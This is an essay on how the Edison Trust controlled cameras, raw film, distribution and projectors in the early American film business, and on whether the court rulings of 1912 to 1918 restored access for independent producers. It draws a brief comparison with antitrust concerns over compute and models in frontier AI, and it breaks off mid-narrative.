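# Do court victories over a monopoly restore access to an essential input? The Edison Trust and frontier AI

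## What is the question, and what does it mean to restore access?

The Motion Picture Patents Company, better known as the Edison Trust, was an alliance of film producers and patent owners that tried to control the American film business from December 1908. Its members put sixteen patents on cameras, film and projectors under common control (a patent pool) and licensed producers, distributors and theatres of their choosing. Eastman Kodak, the main maker of unexposed film, signed a contract with them to sell only to licensed producers. Companies that worked without a licence were called independents. A federal court found in 1915 that the Trust had broken antitrust law, and the Trust gave up its appeal in 1918.

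The episode bears on a general question about essential inputs, the things a firm must have to compete and cannot readily replace. When a court rules against a small group that controls such an input, do outsiders gain access to it?

The Trust's rivals had largely regained access before the 1915 decision against it, and the companies that later dominated the business came from among these independents, as the economic historian Gerben Bakker describes. According to a common account, the Supreme Court cancelled the patent on raw film in 1912 and all the Trust's other patents in 1915, which made independent film legal but left small producers shut out in practice. That account also gets the rulings wrong. Lower courts issued both of them, the 1915 ruling cancelled no patent, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on the Trust's patents until 1917.

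### The film business in 1908

A producer shot a film and sold or leased prints to an exchange, the distributor of the day, which rented them to theatres. The theatres usually charged the public five cents. The film historian Eileen Bowser explains in *A Game of Freeze-Out* that theatres changed their programmes twice a week or even daily, so it made little sense for them to own films they would show only a few times.

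Charles Musser, in *Nickels Count*, dates the theatre boom to June 1905, when the vaudeville magnate Harry Davis opened a storefront picture house in Pittsburgh and called it the Nickelodeon. Imitators needed an empty shop, some chairs and a projector. The journalist Joseph Medill Patterson (1907), in *The Nickelodeons*, put the running costs of a typical house at $190 a week, including $50 for film rental and $40 for the building. At five cents a head, 3,800 customers covered that. A house with 199 seats and twelve shows a day could draw that many in two days if every show was full.

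Nobody knows exactly how many nickelodeons there were. Bowser's chapter *The Nickelodeon* gives a trade estimate of 2,500 at the start of 1907 and a newspaper's figure of about 8,000 by July 1908. It also notes that theatres opened and closed constantly and that most counts mix true nickelodeons with other venues. Even so, growth that large is hard to attribute to counting errors.

Film production did not keep up. By Bowser's figures, only about 1,200 films reached American screens in 1907, and American companies made only about 400 of them. Nearly all of the 1,200 were shorter than a reel (roughly fifteen minutes). *The Early Nickelodeon Era*, from the Edison Papers project at Rutgers, reports that the French company Pathé alone supplied more than 35 per cent of the films shown between 1906 and 1908, though that share is based on a survey of theatres around New York. One reason for the lag,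 according to Musser's *Production as the Nickelodeon Era Begins*, is that opening a theatre or an exchange was quicker and much cheaper than expanding production.

So there was room for new producers. A newcomer needed four things:

- **A camera.** Edison claimed patent rights over nearly every type in commercial use.
- **Raw film**, meaning unexposed stock. Bowser describes Eastman Kodak as, for practical purposes, the only American manufacturer, though Lumière made stock in France.
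- **Distribution.** Exchanges had to be willing to carry the newcomer's prints, and they wanted a steady weekly supply.
- **Screens.** By the Trust's own round numbers for May 1909, 6,000 of the country's 8,000 theatres held its licence.

A producer needed all four to do business. The Trust sought to control them all through patents, contracts and eventually its own distribution company.

### What a patent owner can do, and what a court can undo

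A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed term, which in the United States was then seventeen years. The owner may license the invention for a royalty or refuse to license it at all. If someone uses it without permission, the owner can sue for damages and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop.

The injunction was the greater threat to a film producer, because a company barred from using its camera soon has nothing to sell. The patent owner could also get one before a case ended. After an appeals court upheld most of Edison's camera patent in March 1907, Edison asked a federal court in Illinois for a preliminary injunction against Selig, a rival producer. The judge sided with Edison that October, according to the opinion in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Laemmle*, a later suit over the same patent.

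A defendant can fight back by attacking the patent itself. Every patent ends in numbered claims, each of which defines something the owner may keep others from using, and a court can declare a claim invalid if, for instance, the patentee did not invent the thing it describes. The 1912 ruling did this. In the case behind the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Chicago Film Exchange v. Motion Picture Patents Co* (1912), a trial court had upheld Edison's claim to perforated film carrying a sequence of photographs, found that an exchange infringed it, and granted an injunction. The appeals court held that Edison had not invented the film. With the claim void, there was nothing left to infringe and no ground for the injunction. (The trial court bore the name "Supreme Court of the District of Columbia", as its decree in Moving Picture News (1912) shows. That may be how a Supreme Court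 got into the common account.)

In principle, an invalid patent claim no longer binds anyone. At the time, however, an owner who lost on validity in one court could still assert the same claim against a different defendant in another.

A ruling that a patent is not infringed does much less, because it leaves the patent standing and clears only the product in dispute. According to a period report that Silent Era reproduces in *Edison Company vs. American Mutoscope & Biograph Company*, the same March 1907 decision held that the Biograph company's camera fell outside Edison's patent, while every other commercial camera that moved perforated film with a sprocket fell within it. The decision cleared Biograph but left its competitors worse off than before.

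Antitrust law deals with conduct. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation and combinations that restrain trade, so a company can break the Act by how it uses a valid patent. The U.S. District Court's decree in *The United States of America vs. Motion Picture Patents Company*, which put the 1915 ruling into effect, declared the Trust's licence agreements illegal and barred the members from enforcing them. But its eighth paragraph left the patents' owners free to grant lawful licences and collect royalties in future. A producer who needed a patent that was still in force therefore still had to get permission to use it.

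### Three meanings of restored access

Someone who says that a ruling "restored access" may mean that outsiders gained the legal right to use the input, that they could actually obtain it, or that they could compete once they had it. One of these can happen without another more often than one might expect, and the film business has examples from before and after the Trust began.

A producer could have a sound legal right and a willing supplier and still be some way from being able to compete alone, as Biograph was at the start of 1908. It had just won the legal right to use its own camera. It also had raw film, because Eastman Kodak did not want to lose an established customer and insisted on supplying it. But Biograph could not make enough films by itself to fill an exchange's weekly programme, so it licensed importers of foreign films to strengthen its position.

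An input can also come on sale before buyers are legally free to use it. In February 1911 the Trust and Eastman Kodak amended their contract so that Kodak could sell to independents. Independents could then buy the stock, but no court had yet ruled that they were free to put moving pictures on it. Edison's claim on motion-picture film was still in force, and the trial court in Washington upheld it ten months later.

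From here on, "access" without a qualifier means an outsider's ability to get the input, or a workable substitute, on terms that let the outsider compete. A legal right and a source of supply both help, but neither is enough to show that access exists.

### A simple entry condition

A bit of arithmetic makes the distinction easier to use. The following is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for the film business of 1908. An outsider enters a market when

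R > K + L

where R is the revenue it expects, K is the cost of everything the legal right does not cover (equipment, materials, staff, distribution), and L is the cost of legal exclusion. L includes royalties for a firm that can get a licence. For a firm that cannot, it includes lawyers' bills and the risk of an injunction. A ruling against the right lowers L and leaves K where it was. It therefore changes the outcome only for a firm that could have covered K all along and that L was keeping out.

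Suppose a small producer expects $30,000 in revenue over a year and would spend $20,000 making and selling its films. The patent owner refuses it a licence. Defending a lawsuit would cost $9,000, and a one-in-five chance of an injunction that would wipe out the year's revenue adds an expected loss of $6,000. L is then $15,000, which brings total costs to $35,000, so the producer stays out. If a court voids the patent, L falls to zero, total costs fall to $20,000, and the producer enters.

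If audiences instead want long films with famous actors, the producer expects to earn $100,000 but would have to spend $110,000. With the same legal bill and the same one-in-five risk, L is $29,000. When the court voids the patent, L again falls to zero. That is almost twice the reduction in the first case, but the producer still stays out because it would lose $10,000. Only something that lowered K or raised R would help, such as cheaper distribution or access to better theatres.

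L is hard to measure in practice, partly because so much of it is fear of being sued. From 1909 the Trust charged licensed theatres a royalty of only two dollars a week, about one per cent of the running costs Patterson had listed two years earlier. The fee had force because anyone who used a projector without paying faced the threat of a lawsuit. Legal exclusion can also keep firms out without a judgment against any of them. In film production, the Edison Papers essay finds that Edison's suits created financial uncertainty and deterred outside investment, and Bowser notes that a small firm often could not afford to fight even a case it might win.

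The condition also leaves out how K, L and R can affect one another and change over time. K can depend on L, because a supplier may hold back for fear of being sued itself. Eastman Kodak would have risked a suit for contributory infringement (liability for helping someone else infringe) had it sold film to unlicensed producers. A ruling against the patent could remove that fear and so reduce K as well. But the ruling could also reduce R, because it would free every outsider, and each may expect less revenue once the others arrive. K can also grow during the litigation. Bakker describes how producers in the 1910s began to outspend one another on long films, stars and sets, so a firm that L alone had kept out in 1908 might have been unable to afford K a few years later.

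### Why the question comes up for frontier AI

Lawyers and regulators now face a version of this question about frontier AI, the most capable models available. Training and running these models takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough compute can use to run the model. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (Berin, Suzor and Cerione, 2026) observes that a handful of companies largely control the chips, the cloud infrastructure and the large language models. American and European regulators are investigating the risk of monopolisation, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) describes a possible suit over the financing that Nvidia, the chip designer, set up to help cloud companies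 buy its chips. Whether a win in court would let newcomers in depends on how far legal exclusion, rather than the cost of competing, keeps them out. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes tracking entry and access to strategic inputs as separate indices. The size of the cost, K, is also uncertain. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures for the AI market, two with low capital barriers to entry and two with high ones, and considers the market's structure unsettled.

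## How did the Edison Trust shut rivals out?

The Trust grew out of a settlement between Edison and Biograph, which could each sue the other. After the March 1907 decision on its camera patent, Edison offered licences to the other producers, approaching Pathé first. Bowser explains in *A Game of Freeze-Out* that Pathé was the only company rich enough to fight the patents in court, and Edison's managers expected the rest to follow if it signed. Pathé signed, and by January 1908 Vitagraph, Lubin, Selig, Kalem and Essanay had also taken licences. Pathé alone paid Edison between $17,000 and $18,000 in royalties that year.

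Biograph held out for an equal share of the royalties. In February 1908 it strengthened its position by buying the Latham patent, which covered a slack loop of film that keeps the strip from breaking as a projector pulls it along. Films under 100 feet did not need the loop, but many films now ran to several hundred feet. According to a government brief in the later antitrust case, *United States of America v. Motion Picture Patents Company and others* (1914), the patent's first owner, the Anthony company, had spent about $11,000 obtaining it, and Ansco, which took over Anthony's assets, sold it to Biograph for $2,500. Neither firm had sued over the patent, and the Trust's witnesses said that both had been too weak financially to do so. If that is true, much of the patent's value depended on having an owner who could afford to enforce it in court.

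In the spring of 1908 Edison sued Biograph's allies and their customers over its film patent, and Biograph responded with suits over the loop and a shutter patent. Biograph also reached an agreement with the Armat company, which owned projector patents. Each side could now threaten the other with an injunction. Frank Dyer of Edison eventually conceded an equal share to Biograph, and in December 1908 the two sides formed the Motion Picture Patents Company, whose rules took effect on 1 January 1909. Edison and Biograph each held nearly half of the company's stock, and a bank kept the certificates so that neither could sell without the other's knowledge.

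They divided the income in a similar way. The government's petition against the Trust, *The United States of America, petitioner, v. Motion Picture Patents Company* (1912), sets out the formula. Vitagraph took a dollar for each projector sold, the other licensed producers shared 24 per cent of the theatre fees, and expenses were deducted next. Edison then received an amount equal to the net royalties on film, and Biograph and Armat shared what remained, up to the same amount.

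A patent pool can be a sensible way to end a deadlock like this one. *Patents, industry control, and the rise of the giant American corporation* (Scott and Spadavecchia, 2023) cites the American aircraft industry of the First World War as a case where pooling resolved a patent war. But Edison and Biograph could have ended their war without keeping everyone else out. They could have licensed any producer willing to pay, and they chose not to.

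### The six patents that mattered

Most of the sixteen patents played little part in the later litigation. The government's lawyers analysed six.

| Patent | What it covered | Contributed by |
|---|---|---|
| Film (reissue 12,192) | Film carrying a sequence of photographs of a moving scene | Edison |
| Camera (reissue 12,037) | A camera with a single fixed lens, a mechanism that moves a strip of film past it in rapid steps, and a shutter that exposes the film while it is at rest | Edison |
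| Latham loop | The slack loop that protects film from strain; the Trust asserted it against cameras as well as projectors | Biograph |
| Jenkins-Armat | The projector movement that holds each picture still for a moment before bringing up the next | Armat |
| Pross | The form of the projector's shutter | Biograph |
| Smith | A framing device, which lines the picture up with the projector's opening | Vitagraph |

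Edison's two patents were reissues, or corrected versions, of a patent granted in 1897. A reissue expires when the original would have, so both ran out in August 1914. The Latham patent lasted until August 1919, and producers could renew their licences each year until then.

Theatres largely ignored the projector patents before the owners pooled them. According to the government's brief, Thomas Armat testified that 5,000 or 6,000 theatres were infringing his patent in 1908 and that he knew of no licence from his company then in use. The Powers company and Edison itself were the main sellers of the infringing projectors. Once the patent owners had stopped fighting one another, they could enforce these patents against the theatres.

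### Suing over cameras

Edison and then the Trust filed about 30 suits over cameras between July 1907 and May 1911, according to *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Laemmle*, and courts granted preliminary injunctions in many of them.

At first, accusing the Trust of monopoly did not help a producer defend a patent suit. In December 1909 the Trust sued Carl Laemmle's Independent Moving Pictures Company (IMP) over a camera of a type that the 1907 decision had found to infringe. IMP replied that the Trust had acquired the patent through a contract that violated the Sherman Act and so had no valid title to it. Judge Noyes rejected the argument and granted an injunction. IMP kept using the camera, and a second judge held the company in contempt.

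The Trust still had trouble enforcing the patent. Infringers used their cameras but did not sell them, so the Trust could not buy one to inspect. To prove infringement, it had to examine a camera's mechanism just before or just after someone filmed with it. Producers barred strangers from their studios and kept bystanders at a distance when they filmed outdoors, and some accused firms disappeared. Judge Mayer, who decided the *Laemmle* case in 1914, accepted the Trust's account of these difficulties.

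The pressure did not drive out every small producer. Fred Balshofer's Crescent Film Company opened in 1908 and closed by the end of that year, and Balshofer blamed Edison's lawyers in his memoirs. The Trust's lawyers constantly targeted David Horsley, another small producer, but he stayed in business. Bowser tells both stories in *General Flimco and the Pushcart Peddlers*, a later chapter of the same history.

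### Closing off raw film

Edison's film patent claimed film with pictures on it, not blank stock, and neither Edison nor the Patents Company made blank stock. The Trust and Eastman Kodak acknowledged this in the recitals of their contract. The trial record of the government's antitrust case, *In the District Court of the United States, for the Eastern District* (1913), reproduces the contract, in which Kodak says it makes its film by "secret processes" and "secret compositions", along with patented invention.

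An independent producer therefore faced two separate obstacles. The Kodak contract and Kodak's secret methods made good raw film hard to obtain. If the producer found some anyway, Edison could sue once the film carried pictures. Kodak was itself the defendant in a dispute over who had invented the process of making raw film, and it eventually paid $5 million to settle the claim of the Reverend Hannibal Goodwin.

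The contract, dated 1 January 1909, can give the impression that the Trust owned the right to make raw film. Under one clause the Patents Company granted Kodak the "sole and exclusive" right to manufacture what the parties called Licensed Film. Since the Patents Company had no film-making process to hand over, the practical value of the clause to Kodak lay in the promise that the Trust would authorise no other manufacturer. The other main terms were these:

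- **Exclusivity.** Kodak agreed not to sell standard-width film for commercial motion pictures in the contract's territory to anyone except the Trust's licensees.
- **Exempted share.** Paragraph 14 of the contract let Kodak sell a further amount, equal to 2.5 per cent of what it supplied to licensees, to customers outside the film business. Kodak could also export, and could sell film no more than about an inch wide.
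- **Price.** Licensees paid at most three cents a foot for unperforated film and three and a quarter cents for perforated, according to the trial record. Kodak could lower these prices.
- **Royalty.** Licensees paid the Trust up to half a cent a foot on top, and Kodak collected it. Only the Trust could agree to reduce it. Edison paid none.

A thousand-foot reel of unperforated film cost a licensee up to $30, plus as much as $5 in royalties. The royalty was half a cent a foot for a producer that bought four million feet or less in a year, and it fell in steps to about a third of a cent above ten million. The lower rate applied to the whole year's purchases, so a producer that bought exactly four million feet owed $20,000 in royalties, while one that bought 4.1 million owed $18,450.

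These charges favoured large firms, but they would hardly have kept a determined newcomer out. The refusal to supply was a much greater obstacle. An independent that could not buy from Kodak had to find another source, which raised K in the entry condition R > K + L, separately from the legal risk in L.

Kodak's reasons for agreeing are less obvious, since a monopoly supplier usually gains from having more customers. Bowser thinks Kodak would have been better off in an open market. But the contract guaranteed it the business of every important American producer, and the Trust released it from claims over past infringement of two patents, including the Latham. Kodak also faced the threat of a suit for contributory infringement if it didn't sign. Bowser thinks the Trust very probably promised to try to keep out foreign film stock as well. Her evidence is a letter of November 1908 in which H.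 N. Marvin of Biograph told the importer George Kleine that his interests would soon lie in "the highest possible tariff on imported goods". The letter is suggestive but doesn't prove that the Trust made Kodak such a promise.

Edison's side had Kodak collect the royalties because they believed this would protect the Trust from the antitrust laws. Kodak could end its exclusive commitment with enough notice, but it would still have to collect the royalties. It kept the original exclusive commitment for about two years, until the 1911 amendment let it supply independents.

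### Licences from the studio to the theatre

Patents and raw film gave the Trust a hold on production, and its licences extended that hold to distribution and exhibition. The petition lists the terms of the nine producers' licences, which were nearly identical. A licensed producer had to use Kodak's film and could lease its prints only to licensed exchanges, on condition that theatres showed them on licensed projectors.

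Producers had previously sold their prints to exchanges, which could rent them out for as long as anyone wanted them. Under the Trust's rules, producers only leased the prints, and exchanges eventually had to return them. An exchange that lost its licence could therefore no longer count on its own library to supply its customers.

New producers could join only with the consent of the existing ones. According to the original petition, this required a majority vote, with each licensee getting one vote for every thousand feet of new subjects. The companies with the most output to protect therefore had the most say over whether to admit a competitor.

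About 150 exchanges signed up for licences from the Trust in early 1909. The Trust could cancel an exchange's licence at once for breaking a rule, or on fourteen days' notice for no reason. William Fox, who owned an exchange in New York, fought the fourteen-day clause and lost. By July about a hundred licensed exchanges remained.

Theatres owed the two-dollar weekly royalty even on projectors they had bought years earlier without conditions. If all 6,000 licensed theatres had paid every week, the fee would have brought in $624,000 a year. Collecting it was troublesome, so the Trust had the exchanges do it, and they added the fee to their rental charges. Competition then led the exchanges to absorb much of it themselves. The theatres' dependence on a continuous supply of films gave the Trust more leverage than the royalty did.

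The producers' licences barred them from supplying films for any projector whose licence the Trust had cancelled. A theatre that showed even one independent film therefore risked losing all its licensed films. This led to foreclosure for independent producers, meaning that they lost customers because of someone else's restrictions. To win a theatre's business, the independents together had to offer enough films to replace everything it might lose, and a theatre that changed its programme daily could need 21 reels a week.

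The Trust also restricted what theatres could show on projectors they had bought outright. It licensed manufacturers to make the machines on condition that buyers used them only for licensed films, and it charged the makers a royalty, typically five dollars a machine. Justice Clarke's 1917 Supreme Court opinion in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Universal Film Mfg. Co.* quoted the plate that one maker had to attach to each projector. The plate limited the machine to pictures that contained Edison's film invention and came from a Trust licensee. It also bound the user to any further terms the Trust set later, and removing the plate ended the right to use the machine. The licence set a minimum price of $150.

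The plate was a tie-in, since it made the use of one product depend on taking another from approved suppliers. It was powerful because the projector had no good substitute. By 1917 some 40,000 of these projectors were in use, and the parties admitted that no other mechanism could show films successfully. The Latham patent, which Biograph had bought for $2,500, covered the projector's mechanism.

### Buying the exchanges

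In April 1910 the Trust's members went into distribution themselves. They set up the General Film Company, with J. J. Kennedy of Biograph as president, to buy the exchanges the Trust had licensed. According to the government's petition, they decided in advance to pay $2,480,000 in cash and $988,800 in preferred stock for all the exchanges.

The purchases cost less than budgeted. By the start of 1912, according to the government's figures, General Film had bought 57 exchanges for $2,243,089 in cash and notes and $794,800 in preferred stock. The average was about $53,000 an exchange, counting the stock at its stated value. The Trust had also cancelled the licences of 42 exchanges since its formation, 21 of them after General Film opened for business. Only one licensed exchange was still outside the company.

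Frank Howard of Boston sold first and did better than many who followed. He received $80,000 over five years and $30,000 in preferred stock for a business he said made about $25,000 a year. Later sellers knew the Trust could end their licences at two weeks' notice. Kennedy maintained that nobody had to sell, and executives of the two companies denied under oath that they had colluded. Bowser finds the denial hard to believe because mostly the same men ran both companies.

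The exception was Fox's Greater New York Film Exchange. When Fox and Kennedy could not agree on a price for the exchange in 1911, the Trust cancelled Fox's licence. Fox then agreed to sell and asked for the licence back so that he could hand over a working business. Once he had it, he refused to sell. The Trust cancelled the licence again, Biograph withheld a shipment of films, and Fox sent for his lawyers. His exchange continued to distribute licensed films during the litigation.

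The pressure on exchanges bears on the economist William Baumol's argument that cartels can spread new technology faster among their members. He thought this benefit usually outweighed their uncertain effect on research. Scott and Spadavecchia reply that his argument assumes members can leave when the arrangement no longer suits them. A firm that depends on a patent licence cannot leave so freely, because the patent's owner can stop its business by withdrawing the licence. General Film's purchases fit their point. The exchange owners had joined a licensing scheme in 1909, and within three years nearly all of them had sold up or lost their licences.

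### Limits on films and prices

Most buyers of raw film paid a royalty of half a cent a foot. Popular histories, such as Greatest Films' *The History of Film*, often say that the Trust limited films to one or two reels and set a price of half a cent a foot for rented prints, probably confusing that price with the royalty. Finished prints were much more expensive, and when the independents set a uniform selling price in late 1909, they chose eleven cents a foot.

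Bowser describes how the Trust limited the supply of film. Each licensed producer released a set number of reels on fixed days, and exchanges took them by standing order at a fixed price per foot. Importers had weekly caps. Kleine could bring in 3,000 feet from his two foreign suppliers. According to the film chronology Terramedia, Pathé could bring in at most 4,000 feet, well below what it could have supplied. General Film also tried to limit the length of theatres' programmes. In Los Angeles in 1911, it held five-cent theatres to three reels and ten-cent theatres to four.

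The producers' licence let the licensees fix, by majority vote, the rental prices that exchanges charged theatres, but the Trust does not seem to have used this power consistently. Bowser finds that exchanges negotiated separately with each theatre, and that rentals were almost the only part of the system without a standard price.

The fixed price per foot had a clearer effect. It gave producers little reason to spend more on any particular picture, because an expensive film sold for the same amount as a cheap one of equal length. Kennedy defended the system in 1914, arguing that bargaining over each film would have interrupted the regular supply and that a producer that raised its average quality would sell more copies. But General Film was learning to serve theatres with fewer copies, so producers had less to gain from making better films.

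### The Trust's defence

The Trust's members presented all this as a service to the industry, which did have real problems. In 1907 theatres showed prints so scratched that it seemed to be raining in the picture, and some managers bribed exchange staff to get good ones. Exchanges also copied films without permission. The producers wanted to retire worn prints, stop the copying and give theatres a dependable schedule. Kennedy later justified General Film in similar terms, saying that exchanges had been extorting kickbacks from theatres and favouring the ones they owned.

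Bowser suspects that the producers minded most that exchanges and theatres were earning a better return than they were. Still, she credits the Trust with making supply predictable enough in 1909 for producers to invest in larger studios and staffs. The independents' conduct lends this some support. They hated the Trust and had little reason to copy its methods unless the methods were useful, yet they adopted regular release days and a uniform price, and barred discounts for a film's first thirty days.

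The same evidence weakens the case for exclusion, because the independents introduced this order without a patent pool or a monopoly on raw film. Concern for quality doesn't explain the Trust's choice of members very well either. The Trust refused a licence to Edwin Thanhouser, an experienced theatre manager. He made films anyway, using professional stage actors, and released his first in March 1910. Within a couple of months the trade was praising his version of *The Winter's Tale*.

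Fire safety was a stronger argument. Ordinary film had a nitrate base that burned fiercely, and there had been several disastrous or nearly disastrous fires. In the spring of 1909 Kodak brought out a non-inflammable film, which the trade called "N.I." stock. Under a separate contract, also in the trial record, licensees paid half a cent a foot more for it than for ordinary film. The contract let Kodak sell it to former licensees but gave them no licence to make motion pictures on it. Independents could not openly buy it.

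The city of Newark, New Jersey, then ruled that theatres there could show only non-inflammable (N.I.) film after 11 January 1910. The Trust announced that its members were issuing all their films on the new stock. Most American independents had no lawful way to get Kodak's version, so the fire rule also limited who could supply Newark's theatres. Bowser thinks it very possible that the Trust was behind the rule, but this is a suspicion. The rule did not shut out every independent. Great Northern, the American arm of the Danish producer Nordisk, also promised N.I. prints, which it could offer because its parent could buy Kodak film in Europe. Lumière had announced its own non-inflammable stock in October 1909, though little came of it.

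Kodak's stock failed in use. It needed a special cement, and early rolls were too thick to fit on a normal reel or into the projector's magazine. The chemicals that kept the film flexible evaporated too quickly, leaving it dry and brittle, so splices came apart and perforations tore. Kodak's researchers worked on the problem for years but didn't solve it while the Trust existed, and the licensed producers went back to nitrate. The Trust, which had promoted safety heavily, now had to warn exchanges and theatres that they were handling highly inflammable film again, and it tried to do so without alarming the public or fire officials.

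## What did the courts decide between 1912 and 1918?

Judges in New York, Washington and Philadelphia each ruled on part of the Trust's system, with mixed results. An appeals court voided Edison's patent claim to film in 1912, but a trial court upheld his camera patent in 1914. Both patents expired on 31 August 1914, more than a year before the antitrust decision. The U.S. Supreme Court decided only one Trust case, in April 1917.

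Two Supreme Court decisions may help explain the mistake in the common account. The first, a 1912 patent decision about an office duplicating machine, helped the Trust. The second, in 1915, allowed Ohio to censor films and had nothing to do with patents.

### The claim to film

Edison's original patent of 1897 contained four claims to a camera and two to film. In March 1902, long before the Trust existed, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *Edison v. American Mutoscope Co* that three camera claims and one film claim were invalid (Wallace, 1902). "He was not the inventor of the film," Judge Wallace wrote of Edison. Wallace regarded the film claim as a kind of insurance that would let Edison monopolise whatever the camera produced if the camera itself turned out to be unpatentable. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

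Edison then split the patent into separate reissues for the camera and the film. The Patent Office granted film reissue 12,192 in January 1904, after one more correction restored the word "equidistant" to the description of the photographs. Claim 1 covered a strip of film carrying sharp, evenly spaced photographs of a moving scene from a single point of view. Claim 2 covered the same strip with perforated edges.

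The Washington trial court issued its decree upholding claim 2 on 23 December 1911. Justice Wendell Stafford granted the injunction against the Chicago Film Exchange and ordered an auditor to work out what the exchange owed in profits and damages, going back to 1904. Moving Picture News printed his decree under the Trust's name and address.

The victory lasted less than a year. On 2 December 1912, Chief Justice Shepard (1912), writing for the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, reversed the decree in *Chicago Film Exchange v. Motion Picture Patents Company*. He considered each part of the claimed film. George Eastman had supplied the flexible, transparent strip, improving it until it worked in Edison's camera. The perforations only let the camera's toothed wheels pull the strip along. Edison had compared this arrangement to the Wheatstone telegraph in an 1889 filing, and a French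 patent already showed perforated photographic film. The sharpness and spacing of the photographs were a real advance, but Shepard attributed them to the camera, which he thought was Edison's true invention.

Edison's own statements counted against him in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The court quoted his testimony from the earlier Mutoscope suit, in which a lawyer asked whether he had thought of the film as something he invented. "No. I did not regard the film as a part of my invention," Edison answered, and he said he looked to the people who made it for that. His side had also told the Patent Office that the film differed from earlier films largely because of the new apparatus. He applied for the patent in August 1891 but did not claim the film until December 1896.

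The testimony is less damning than it sounds, because Edison was mostly answering questions about the material. He could have credited Eastman with inventing the celluloid strip and still said that he himself invented a strip with pictures arranged in a particular way. The Trust's lawyers argued something close to that. To void the patent claim, Shepard also had to find that the arrangement was simply what the camera produced.

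His ruling covered only claim 2. The same reasoning seems to defeat claim 1, which described the same film without the perforations, but the court did not rule on it. The decision also did not stop the Trust from suing elsewhere, and on 9 April 1913 it brought a new action on the film patent in New Jersey.

In *United States of America v. Motion Picture Patents Company and others*, the government's lawyers called this a manoeuvre to influence the antitrust case. They argued that other producers had openly made and distributed films in that part of the country for nine years while the patent's owners did nothing. They also said that no court had ever sustained the film patent, overlooking Stafford's decree, which had been reversed. The New Jersey action was still pending when they wrote in 1914, and the patent expired that August.

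### The camera patents

Edison's camera patent lasted longer in court, although the Trust nearly lost the use of it through a procedural mistake. The March 1907 decision had upheld three claims of the camera reissue and voided claim 4 as functional, meaning that it claimed a result rather than a particular mechanism. The owner could still sue on the valid claims, but only if it formally gave up the void one without unreasonable delay. Edison and the Trust kept suing without giving it up.

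Atlas and Yankee, two film companies under the same owners, raised this as a defence in November 1910, but Judge Lacombe granted preliminary injunctions against them. The Second Circuit reversed him on 8 May 1911, finding the Trust's case "too doubtful" for injunctions before trial. The Trust's lawyers applied for a new reissue sixteen days after the reversal, as Judge Mayer recounts in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Laemmle*. The Patent Office granted reissue 13,329 that December, with claim 4 narrowed and a fifth claim drafted to match the 1907 decision.

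By surrendering the old patent for a new reissue, the Trust gave up all claims for infringement before the reissue. It also failed to regain its quick injunctions. When it asked for them under the new reissue in March 1912, Lacombe refused, and the Trust did not appeal. Carl Laemmle's companies therefore faced no injunction under the new reissue until their case reached a full hearing in 1914. That delay may have been worth more to a producer than a ruling on validity.

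The Trust also tried to use the Latham loop patent against cameras, which would have given it a patent covering them until August 1919, five years after Edison's expired. Learned Hand, the trial judge, rejected the attempt, reasoning that an inventor gives the public whatever he does not claim. He admitted that he had at first leaned strongly towards the Trust, because the defence seemed to exploit vague wording in the patent, but the history of the application changed his mind. Latham had originally described a projector that held each picture still so that enough light could pass through it. He added wording broad enough to cover a camera about six years later, after other people had spent money relying on the narrower version.

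On 10 August 1912, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Hand's decision in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Independent Moving Pictures Co. of America*, with Judge Coxe dissenting. The Trust lost because cameras did not infringe the patent. Hand had expressly declined to decide whether the patent was valid, so the Trust could still assert it against projectors.

In 1914 the Trust won the main camera case, *Laemmle*. The defendants cited 49 earlier patents and publications to show that Edison had invented nothing new, but only 25 of them predated his work in the summer of 1889. Their best evidence came from telegraph instruments, some of which already moved a tape forward in steps. Judge Mayer asked why, if the idea was so obvious, nobody had put the Wheatstone telegraph's mechanism into a motion-picture camera between 1858 and 1889.

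Wallace had given a fairly good answer twelve years earlier. Inventors had lacked a suitable film, and adapting a camera to celluloid took only moderate ingenuity once it became available. Mayer replied that the appeals court had settled the main point in 1907 and that a trial judge could not overrule it.

The defendants also argued that the Trust had waited too long to correct its patent through a reissue. Mayer rejected this because the new claims were narrower than the old one and took nothing further from the public. He held that the defendants' camera infringed four of the five claims. He dismissed the case against Laemmle personally for lack of evidence, but held that the Trust was entitled to a decree against his companies. Mayer remarked that the defendants had still "done very well from a practical standpoint", because the Trust could recover nothing for the years before December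 1911.

An injunction under this judgment could have lasted only a few months, because the reissued patent expired that August. No court had cancelled the camera patent's main claims, and a judge had upheld them in the year they expired.

### Which films a projector may show

After August 1914 the Trust's tie-in on projectors depended on the Latham patent. The Supreme Court ruled twice in five years on the broader question of whether a patent on a machine let its owner control what people used with it, and reached opposite answers.

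On 11 March 1912, the Supreme Court decided *Henry v. A.B. Dick Company* by four votes to three (Lurton, 1912). A.B. Dick sold its patented mimeograph, an office duplicating machine, with a notice that buyers could use it only with the company's own stencil paper, ink and other supplies. Sidney Henry knew about the notice and sold ink to a buyer of the machine. The ink was not patented, but the majority held that Henry could be liable for contributing to infringement of the machine's patent. The Trust had nearly the same arrangement for projectors, with films in place of ink, so a producer that supplied unlicensed films to a theatre with a licensed projector now risked the same liability.

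On 20 June 1912, three months after the mimeograph decision, the Trust signed a projector licence with the Precision Machine Company that eventually brought the issue back to the Supreme Court. Precision sold one of its projectors, with the plate restricting the films it could show, to the company that ran a theatre on 72nd Street in New York.

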